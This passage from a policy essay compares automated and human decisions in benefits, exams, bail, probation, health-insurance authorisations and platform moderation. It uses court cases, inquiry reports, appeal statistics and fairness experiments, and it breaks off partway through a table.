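In October 2020 the UK government laid regulations that let it move a wage into a different assessment period, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. A minister told Parliament that the department knew of around 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings. The minister added that many people with two wages in one period lose nothing overall, which is true of those without a work allowance. Even so, most of the people affected had apparently never complained. Some were still seeking corrections years later. In *JN v Secretary of State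 for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four awards from 2020 and told the department to decide them again.

### Paid every four weeks

Sharon Pantellerisco worked sixteen hours a week caring for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. A benefit cap limited her household's benefits to £1,666.67 a month. The cap doesn't apply in any assessment period in which a claimant receives at least a month's pay for sixteen hours a week at the minimum wage, which was 16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12, or about £569. Each of her four-weekly payments was about £525, so the cap applied in any assessment period in which she received only one.

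She therefore worked exactly the hours on which the threshold was based, but her earnings still fell £44 short of it in eleven periods out of twelve. In the twelfth, she was paid twice and passed easily. The cap cost her about £490 in each of the eleven months, according to the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Over a year that would be about £5,400, or eleven times what Johnson lost.

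A High Court judge, Mr Justice Garnham, thought the reasoning in *Johnson* applied to Pantellerisco with even greater force. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, saw it as a case about fine-tuning the scheme. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, as the scheme expected, but the banks' closing days pushed some wages into the wrong period. Pantellerisco's pay cycle didn't match the calendar month at all. To help her, the department would have had to treat her as having received money that hadn't arrived yet, departing from the principle that awards follow actual receipts. Ministers had chosen that principle deliberately, and both Houses of Parliament had approved it.

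The court also took a different view of how hard the system would be to change. Employers' tax returns already recorded how often each worker was paid, and Garnham concluded from this that the department could automate a solution. Underhill replied that knowing how often someone is paid doesn't settle how to count wages that haven't arrived, especially for people with several jobs or fluctuating pay. The judgment mentions no estimate like the £7.35 million in *Johnson*. Underhill acknowledged that the department hadn't developed its concerns in any detail, but thought they deserved respect. He also found it unsatisfactory that Pantellerisco's side had offered no specific proposal.

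The judges in *Johnson* rejected fairly detailed evidence about cost because they could see a solution, while those in *Pantellerisco* accepted much thinner evidence because nobody had shown them one. The size of the loss mattered less than how central the rule was to the scheme. That is a defensible view of the courts' role, but it is little comfort to the person with the larger loss. Pantellerisco eventually escaped the cap by finding an employer who paid her monthly for the same hours at the same wage.

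The department said it was considering changing how it treats pay cycles. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, had suggested an averaging method that officials already applied by hand elsewhere in Universal Credit. The ruling didn't require the department to use this method. The claimant in *Secretary of State for Work & Pensions v SM*, an Upper Tribunal case that had waited for the *Pantellerisco* judgment, also lost.

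### Robodebt

In Australia, averaging people's income produced debts that they didn't owe, although averaging would have helped Pantellerisco. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period to get a notional figure for each fortnight, and compared that figure with what they had reported while receiving benefits. Anyone who had reported less had to explain the difference, and those who didn't were treated as owing a debt, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes.

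Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average for the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. An article in Austaxpolicy, whose author also wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, notes that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

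This woman doesn't need an exception, because the law already supports her. The benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and her reply corrects the facts. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if it was based only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate.

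Under Robodebt, people could offer reasons why they did not owe a debt, but they had to gather the evidence. They needed old payslips and bank statements, and some letters gave no contact number, according to Amy Schneider in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Before the scheme, officials had contacted recipients and employers themselves. Under the scheme, the government treated a failure to respond as an admission that the person owed the debt.

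The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the people it contacted did owe money, based on the real income details they sent in, and they receive nothing from the settlement.

The software was only partly to blame. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the aftermath, counts a manual programme as the scheme's first version. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the difficulty by not mentioning averaging. Tribunal members then ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, but the government kept using it. Those claimants had appealed to a human who listened and agreed with them, but their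 wins did not help others who later received letters.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain explanations of how such decisions work, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that officials consider hardship and, in most cases, stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023. However, the report recommended only that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation.

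Compensation has taken longer. A 2021 settlement of about $112 million came before the inquiry uncovered what officials knew. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved another settlement, worth up to $548.5 million, and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". People who choose a fixed payment should have it by February 2027, while those who want an individual assessment may wait until July 2028. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the inquiry referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

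### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials enforced a harsh rule manually, and judges upheld it for years. The tax administration paid parents childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, officials could cancel the whole year's benefit and demand it back. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €10,000 but could document only €900 of her €1,000 share would owe the entire €10,000.

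From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials weren't told why the model had given a high score. Officials also targeted whole groups without using the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax administration for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one fraud investigation. People, not software, stopped the payments, considered the objections and refused payment plans to parents whom they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

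Judges, like officials, thought they could do nothing for the parents who went to court. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that the law required full repayment, whatever the consequences for the family. Officials could cite its rulings to justify the strict rule. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the administration could reclaim a proportionate amount and had to weigh the effect on the parent. It did so under the existing law, so the strict rule had been partly a matter of interpretation.

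As in Australia, someone inside the government had objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice.

A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, which gave officials the authority they had lacked, but they still have to be willing to use it. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that similar scandals could happen again.

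### The 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that decide most university places. It wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then used a statistical model to calculate how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's results over the previous three years and on how that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. In larger classes, Ofqual assigned these grades in rank order and did not use the teachers' estimates.

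Suppose the model allotted no A*, two As and five Bs (invented numbers) to a class of twenty at a school with a weak record. The top-ranked pupil would get an A, even if her teachers were certain that she would have earned an A*. Her earlier results could slightly raise the class's allotment, but the model had no way to treat her as an exception. Pupils in classes of five or fewer received the grades their teachers gave them.

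On 13 August nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had estimated. A pupil couldn't appeal by arguing that she was better than her school's record. Her school could appeal, but mainly over errors in the data or because its past results were a poor guide to the whole year group, for instance after a boys' school had begun to admit girls. Nobody could challenge a teacher's ranking. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn and be tested on their own merits, but that was too late for a university place that September.

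Britain's data protection regulator reported at the time that Ofqual held that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The teachers, who knew the pupils better than anyone, were involved only before the model ran and had no say over the result.

The government gave way on 17 August, before any court had ruled, and let pupils keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. As a result, about 38 per cent of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before, and popular universities had to find room for far more students than they had planned. Some of the model's reductions must have been right. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it used teachers' grades without such a model and gave pupils a wider right of appeal. Ordinary exams returned in 2022.

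### What a human could have changed

A right to a human decision would probably have helped most in Robodebt, because the law already required facts that an official could get by phoning an employer. It would have done little for the Dutch parents, who dealt with humans at every stage. Of the four ways of shutting out an exception, lack of authority caused more of the harm in the Universal Credit and Dutch cases than the lack of a place to record the facts. The exams needed both a place to record evidence about an individual pupil and someone with the power to act on it.

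Automation still mattered in *Johnson* because it gave the government an excuse. The department could concede that it had no reason for the arbitrary rule and argue that the computer made change too expensive, whereas a minister defending the rule on its merits would have had to find a reason. Underhill rightly observed that any workable scheme may need clear rules, with or without computers, but an official with a calculator could have moved Johnson's wage to the right month without rebuilding any software.

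Where people won, the remedy was usually a new rule for everybody in their position. This fits Huq's preference for repairing a system over reviewing complaints one at a time, but it may also reflect which grievances reach court. Thousands of people with the same problem can attract a charity, a law firm and journalists. The applicant who is one dollar over the limit because she covered a sick colleague's late shift has no such group behind her, and her case would probably produce no judgment. These cases also can't show how often automated systems turn away a good request for an exception, because they leave out the people who gave up and those who asked and got what they wanted.

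These cases also can't show what humans alone would have done. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to an online copy of the inquiry's overview, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme raised unlawful debts against roughly 100,000 people a year. Officials working at the old pace couldn't have harmed so many people so quickly, but we can't tell from these figures how many mistakes they made per file. The Dutch officials also worked by hand, and they could take a whole year's benefit from a family over a small part of its childcare bill.

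## Field records of human appeals and overrides

The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt's averaging were right about the law, but human reviewers sometimes make mistakes. A reviewer who can overturn a wrongful denial can also overturn a correct one, so appeals may remove errors or add them.

### The arithmetic of appeals

The effect depends on how many people appeal and how many of them win:

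- errors removed = wrongful denials × their appeal rate × their reversal rate
- errors added = correct denials × their appeal rate × their reversal rate
- net gain = errors removed − errors added

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. If 40 per cent of those 500 appeal and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed, reviewers correct 140 wrongful denials. If 10 per cent of the other 9,500 appeal and 10 per cent of those appeals succeed, reviewers wrongly approve 95 people. The agency makes 45 fewer errors overall.

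The gain is small because correct denials far outnumber wrongful ones, and 950 correctly refused people appeal compared with 200 wrongly refused. If the correctly refused win 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, reviewers create 190 wrongful grants while correcting 140 wrongful denials, leaving the agency with 50 more errors. The break-even win rate for the correctly refused is 140 ÷ 950, or 14.7 per cent. To avoid adding errors overall, reviewers must be at least 4.75 times as likely to reverse a wrongful denial as a correct one.

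| Invented case | Errors removed | Errors added | Net gain | Break-even win rate for the correctly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 140 | 95 | 45 | 14.7% |
| The correctly refused win 20% of appeals | 140 | 190 | −50 | 14.7% |
| The wrongly refused appeal half as often | 70 | 95 | −25 | 7.4% |
| A wrongful denial counts double | 140, counted as 280 | 95 | 185 | 29.5% |
| It counts double and the wrongly refused appeal half as often | 70, counted as 140 | 95 | 45 | 14.7% |

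Counting a wrongful denial double seems reasonable if it can make a family lose its home while a wrongful grant costs the agency some money. But if people who are wrongly denied appeal half as often, that exactly cancels the extra weight. Real appeal rates can be far lower than those in the table. In the Universal Credit payday cases, about 1,000 of the perhaps 85,000 affected claimants had disputed their earnings.

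Appeals also help less when the original decisions are more accurate. At the starting case's appeal and win rates, review does more harm than good if fewer than about 345 of the 10,000 denials are wrong. This supports Huq's view that human review would be superfluous if the machine were good enough, but it also means that review is valuable when the machine makes many mistakes.

The arithmetic depends on classing every denial as either right or wrong. If the law lets officials waive the limit for hardship, a reviewer who grants the one-dollar applicant's appeal corrects a wrongful denial. Otherwise, the reviewer creates a wrongful grant. Most field studies compare decisions with the written rules or with later events such as an arrest, so they are poor evidence of whether officials grant the right exceptions.

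### Catherine and Elizabeth Taylor

Huq borrows Adam Samaha's phrase "undue process" for procedures that do more harm than good. He uses "Catherine Taylors" for people who have a real mistake to report, and "Elizabeth Taylors" for people who were correctly refused but appeal anyway.

Huq's doubts about who complains and whether officials can spot false stories amount to a prediction that people wrongly denied and people correctly denied will appeal and win at similar rates. Even if the win rates stayed at 70 per cent for the wrongly denied and 10 per cent for the correctly denied, a 20 per cent appeal rate in both groups would lead reviewers to correct 70 wrongful denials and create 190 wrongful grants. To break even, reviewers would have to be nineteen times as likely to reverse a wrongful denial as a correct one. Huq supports his prediction with economic theory about signalling, not with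 data on who appeals.

Limiting appeals to people with borderline scores looks better on these figures than it does in Huq's account. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 denials are borderline and that 300 of the 500 mistakes are among them. With the original appeal and win rates, reviewers would correct 84 wrongful denials and create 17 wrongful grants. The net gain would rise from 45 to 67, while the number of appeals would fall from 1,150 to 290. People who were correctly denied could win nearly half their appeals before wrongful grants outnumbered corrections.

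However, the other 200 wrongly refused people could not appeal. They would include broken-leg cases, where the program gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Catherine Taylor might have been one of them, since a report listing five criminal entries would not be a borderline case.

### Probation officers

Appeals reduce errors only if reviewers can tell a mistaken decision from a sound one. Studies of overrides test a similar ability by looking at what happened after officials overrode a tool. Most of the studies Huq relies on concern tools that estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend.

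Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada who were on probation or had left custody. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues summarise the results in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020). Officers overrode the risk assessment tool for 237 people, lowering the risk level for 144 and raising it for 93. For these people, the officers' final risk levels predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original ones, as measured by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend.

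American federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores people from 0 to 18 on fifteen predictors and sorts them into four risk levels. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 initial assessments, of which officers had overridden 9.4 per cent. People whose classifications officers had changed reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level, which suggests that the changes added little information.

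The 2020 study covered 259,571 people in all 94 federal court districts. Officers had overridden the tool's risk level for 27,480 of them, nearly always to raise it, and these changes made the risk levels worse at predicting rearrest. Within two years, police had rearrested 15 per cent of the people with overrides, compared with 18.9 per cent of the whole group. The people with overrides also had lower scores to begin with, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the overrides than it appears. But their lower rearrest rate matches the tool's original prediction, and officers had raised the risk level for most of them.

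Smaller studies of young people found similar results, though their evidence is weaker. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found that officials in Québec overrode the tool for about a third of 597 young people, almost always to a higher risk level, and that this did not improve its predictions. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, predictions were less accurate with overrides, but the difference could have been due to chance.

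These findings are fairly consistent, but they are weaker evidence against appeals than Huq suggests. Only a downward override, in which an officer lowers somebody's risk level, resembles a successful appeal, and Guay and Parent found that downward and upward overrides had different results.

More than half of the American overrides in the 2020 study (14,252 of 27,480) weren't individual judgments either. They followed court policies that let officers move whole categories of people, such as those convicted of sex offences, to a different level. These officers were applying a second rule on top of the tool's. Such a policy may also aim to prevent a rare but terrible crime, and a count of rearrests for any crime is a poor test of whether it does.

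The override may also change the outcome. An officer who raises someone's risk level supervises that person more closely. If the person then stays out of trouble, the officer may have been wrong about the risk, or the supervision may have worked.

### Judges

One of Huq's examples is the federal sentencing guidelines in the United States, which he calls a very elementary algorithm. The guidelines bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005) and later cases. Research Huq cites found that differences between judges then grew sharply. According to the economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang, they doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities between similar defendants.

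This is good evidence that human discretion makes outcomes less predictable, but it doesn't show how many sentences discretion made wrong. Sentences can be consistent and still unjust, and no later event reveals the correct sentence in the way a rearrest might reveal a mistaken prediction. Huq accepts in a footnote that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed. The racial disparities are harder to defend, since a judge who considers each person's circumstances has no obvious reason to produce them.

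Bail decisions are easier to check. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, the law lets her consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or a new arrest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive a risk score and a recommendation but often override it.

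A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she assesses risk well, so the researchers held the release rate fixed to separate skill from leniency. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm scores as safest.

Some of those 80 will be people the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The court assigns cases almost at random, so lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants, and they release nearly all of those with low scores. The researchers estimated what the detained people would have done by extrapolating from the misconduct observed among these low-scoring defendants.

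On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with seemingly similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that arrest was almost no guide to the next defendant's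 risk.

This is the strongest study of overrides, although it covers one city and relies on extrapolation. It gives each side of the argument something. Individual context can improve a decision, as defenders of human judgment say, and the facts that helped are ones a defendant could explain. But a right to a human decision entitles somebody to a judge, not to one of the best tenth. The judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience whether they were good or bad at this, so a court would struggle to pick the good ones in advance. (The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.)

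### Officials who follow the tool

A reviewer can also fail by overriding too little. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. One explanation is that leniency is less risky for judges when they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

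Political pressure can make judges follow algorithmic recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but defendants' misconduct barely changed.

The clearest case of deference comes from American immigration detention. In June 2017 the risk assessment tool that officers used stopped recommending release for anyone. If officers had judged each person independently, they should have overridden the tool far more often after that, because the detainees hadn't become more dangerous. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the officers' overrides increased only slightly, and that supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did choose release.

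Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which hotline calls need an investigation, with help from a tool that estimates the risk to the child as a score. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, and it displayed mistaken scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

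The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's allegations and other information about the family, so they could notice when a score looked odd. The study shows that people can catch some kinds of machine error without being told to look for them. It doesn't show that more children were safe as a result, because it compared the screeners' decisions with a corrected score, not with what happened to the children. The broken inputs also made the tool worse than usual, and human review is most useful when a tool performs badly.

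### Medicare Advantage

Override studies don't cover the affected person's decision to complain. The largest body of records on that decision comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval (prior authorisation) for many expensive treatments. Some insurers use AI to help review requests, but the published counts don't distinguish denials by software from denials by staff, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

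KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest full counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.

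The figures for 2025 measure something different. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only standard, non-urgent requests to six large insurers, which reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, and KFF weighted the results by enrolment. The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent is therefore not good evidence that appeals have become harder to win.

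An 80 per cent reversal rate describes only the denials that people appealed, so it does not show that most denials are wrong. For example, two insurers could each deny 10,000 requests, receive 1,150 appeals and reverse 928 of them, which matches the 2024 rates. Even if every appeal decision were correct, the first insurer might have made 1,000 wrongful denials, with nearly everyone affected appealing, while the second made 6,000, with about 15 per cent of those affected appealing. Their published figures would be identical, although the first would have left 72 wrongful denials standing and the second 5,072.

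A high reversal rate doesn't prove that review is good. In the invented case at the start, 10,000 denials led to 1,150 appeals, and reviewers reversed 20 per cent of the appealed denials. When the reviewers became easier to fool and review began to do harm, the reversal rate rose to 29 per cent.

Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to the merits. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing at this stage hurts the insurer's public quality rating, so it may prefer to approve the treatment. Other American insurance markets have no such automatic review, and reversal rates there are lower. In 2025 they were 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and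 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

The reversal rate also depends heavily on the treatment. The table shows KFF's figures on care after a hospital stay, plus a final column that multiplies the appeal rate by the reversal rate.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
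| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Nursing facility denials look far worse than the rest when judged by appeals won. The share of all denials that insurers eventually reversed is similar across the three types of care, though neither column gives the error rate.

Still, a 95 per cent reversal rate is hard to explain away entirely. The nursing facility figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The office concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and it worried about the 82 per cent of denials that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials that were appealed.

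Few people appealed, although appealing seems well worth doing at those odds. The patients were leaving hospital, and a denial delayed post-acute care by an average of five to six days even for those who eventually got it. Many families presumably found another arrangement sooner.

### Checking the denials that nobody appealed

Finding the error rate requires examining a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone complained. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and discarded the ineligible ones. Experts in coverage rules reviewed the files. Doctors examined the cases that depended on medical need, and the study counted a treatment as necessary only if a panel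 of three agreed.

The reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. That rate implies about 85,000 such denials a year at these insurers. It is a serious error rate, but far below the 80 per cent that one might infer from the appeals.

Appeals can't have corrected all of these errors. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019. Even if every appeal had contested a wrongful denial and succeeded, more than 40 per cent of the wrongful denials would have stood. This estimate is rough, because the two sources cover slightly different groups of insurers and a sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The share that stood was probably higher. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, reports that the watchdog found insurers reversed 3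 per cent of prior authorisation denials, some of them without an appeal. Those reversals could have corrected at most about a quarter of the wrongful denials.

The 13 and 80 per cent figures may also differ because they rest on different definitions of a wrong denial. The watchdog judged each denial by the records already on file, but a doctor who appeals can add a missing test result, and the insurer may then approve a request it had properly refused on the original evidence. KFF mentions missing documents as one explanation for the high reversal rate. Such an appeal succeeds because of new evidence rather than better human judgment.

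Other insurers had the relevant facts but applied their own rules, which kept them from considering those facts. One denied a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer counted canes and walkers as similar devices and allowed only one every five years, a limit that Medicare's rules don't contain. The doctors on the panel found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane, so Medicare's rules covered the walker without an exception.

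The watchdog also compared human and software errors in a separate sample of denied payments to doctors and hospitals. Staff had overlooked documents in the file, and badly programmed systems had rejected valid claims. One insurer found that the programming error behind one denial might have affected 163 other payment requests. Huq's preference for repairing the system is clearly right here, but the insurer discovered the error only after the watchdog asked about that denial.

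### Social media complaints in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closest to giving people a right to a human decision on request at very large scale. Platforms may remove posts and suspend accounts automatically, but users can complain free of charge. Article 20 requires that qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints and that the decisions not be solely automated. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body.

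Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which draws on platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1 per cent of them. Google Search alone logged 17.8 million complaints, so a change in one company's practice could change the total substantially.

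Platforms received an average of about 226,000 complaints a day in the first two years. At one minute per complaint, reviewing them would take around 470 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The largest platforms could afford that, but a minute is little time to consider a complaint. The law also requires only that staff supervise the decisions, so software could do most of the work. The 50 million reversals therefore don't show how often a person read what the user wrote, or whether software could have handled the complaints equally well.

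Independent bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often than the platforms themselves do. They reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The higher rate might mean that outsiders judge more fairly, but the disputes are also a tiny selection, brought by people persistent enough to go outside the platform. Use of these bodies is growing. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and accepts disputes about content left up as well as content taken down, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reports.

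Users also need to know what they are contesting. The Act requires platforms to explain each restriction and to send a version of the explanation to a public database. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to code them and checking the results by hand. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is very small, and users may have received fuller explanations than the database holds. But a user who knows only which rule the platform applied can't easily judge whether the platform made a mistake, so the decision to complain may depend more on persistence than on having a good case.

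## Experiments on whether people accept reasons and hearings from a machine

Appeal records show how many decisions changed, but whether people feel fairly treated doesn't depend only on whether they win. Psychologists found decades ago that people value having a say apart from its effect on the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite experiments in which people felt less wronged when they had a say, even if it didn't improve the outcome or came too late to change it. In those experiments, the listener was human. Researchers have since replaced the human with a machine to test whether people need a human listener to feel fairly treated, or only need to be heard and answered.

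### The fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference between how fair people rate a decision made by a human and the same decision made by a machine. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) measured it in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, each of whom read one of three stories in which a man named John Smith is refused a request. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

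The researchers randomly varied three things: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm also assessed his credibility and emotions. An "interpretable" decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor counted. Otherwise, participants read that the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

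On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing and an interpretable decision each added about 0.3 points. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points and almost the same increases from a hearing and an interpretable decision.

The two benefits together roughly equal the gap, so an algorithm that gave John a hearing and an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human who gave him neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human who offered both still scored higher. The finding could matter for someone whose claim an official now refuses without a hearing or a clear explanation, but it's a weaker argument for replacing an official who already provides both.

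The gap between ratings of human and algorithmic decisions is real but modest. A randomly chosen participant who read about a human would give a higher rating than one who read about an algorithm about 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The scenario affected ratings far more than whether a human or an algorithm decided. When a human decided, participants rated the maximum sentence about 1.4 points fairer than the refused refund.

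Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found no reliable sign that a hearing helps a human decider more than an algorithm, although the estimated benefit was larger for the human in both experiments. A hearing added 0.47 points for the human and 0.13 for the algorithm in the first experiment, and 0.36 and 0.23 in the second. Either difference could be chance, but a rough pooling of the two is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. People seem to give a machine some credit for holding a hearing, though perhaps less than they give a person.

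They also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decider was, whether it understood John, and whether John would feel he'd had a voice. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. If that's right, much of the objection to machine judges comes from beliefs about their quality, which better machines could change. But the estimates rely on the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge, for example, may rate it as both inaccurate and unfair because of that dislike.

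### Five kinds of refusal letter

John offered reasons at his hearing but got no reply to them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied receiving reasons rather than offering them. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education, and each read three official refusals. The people refused were an asylum seeker housed in Cologne who wanted to move to a centre in Hamburg, near his sister; a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance; and a business psychology graduate who had applied for a master's degree in psychology.

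Half the participants read letters signed "Meyer", and the other half read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automatic. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reasons in all three letters, then rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person. The table shows the average of the two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for participants' backgrounds. The gains are relative to a letter that gave no reasons.

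| Reasons | Words from the university's letter | Gain for human decisions | Gain for automated decisions | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "you cannot be admitted" | | | 0.58 |
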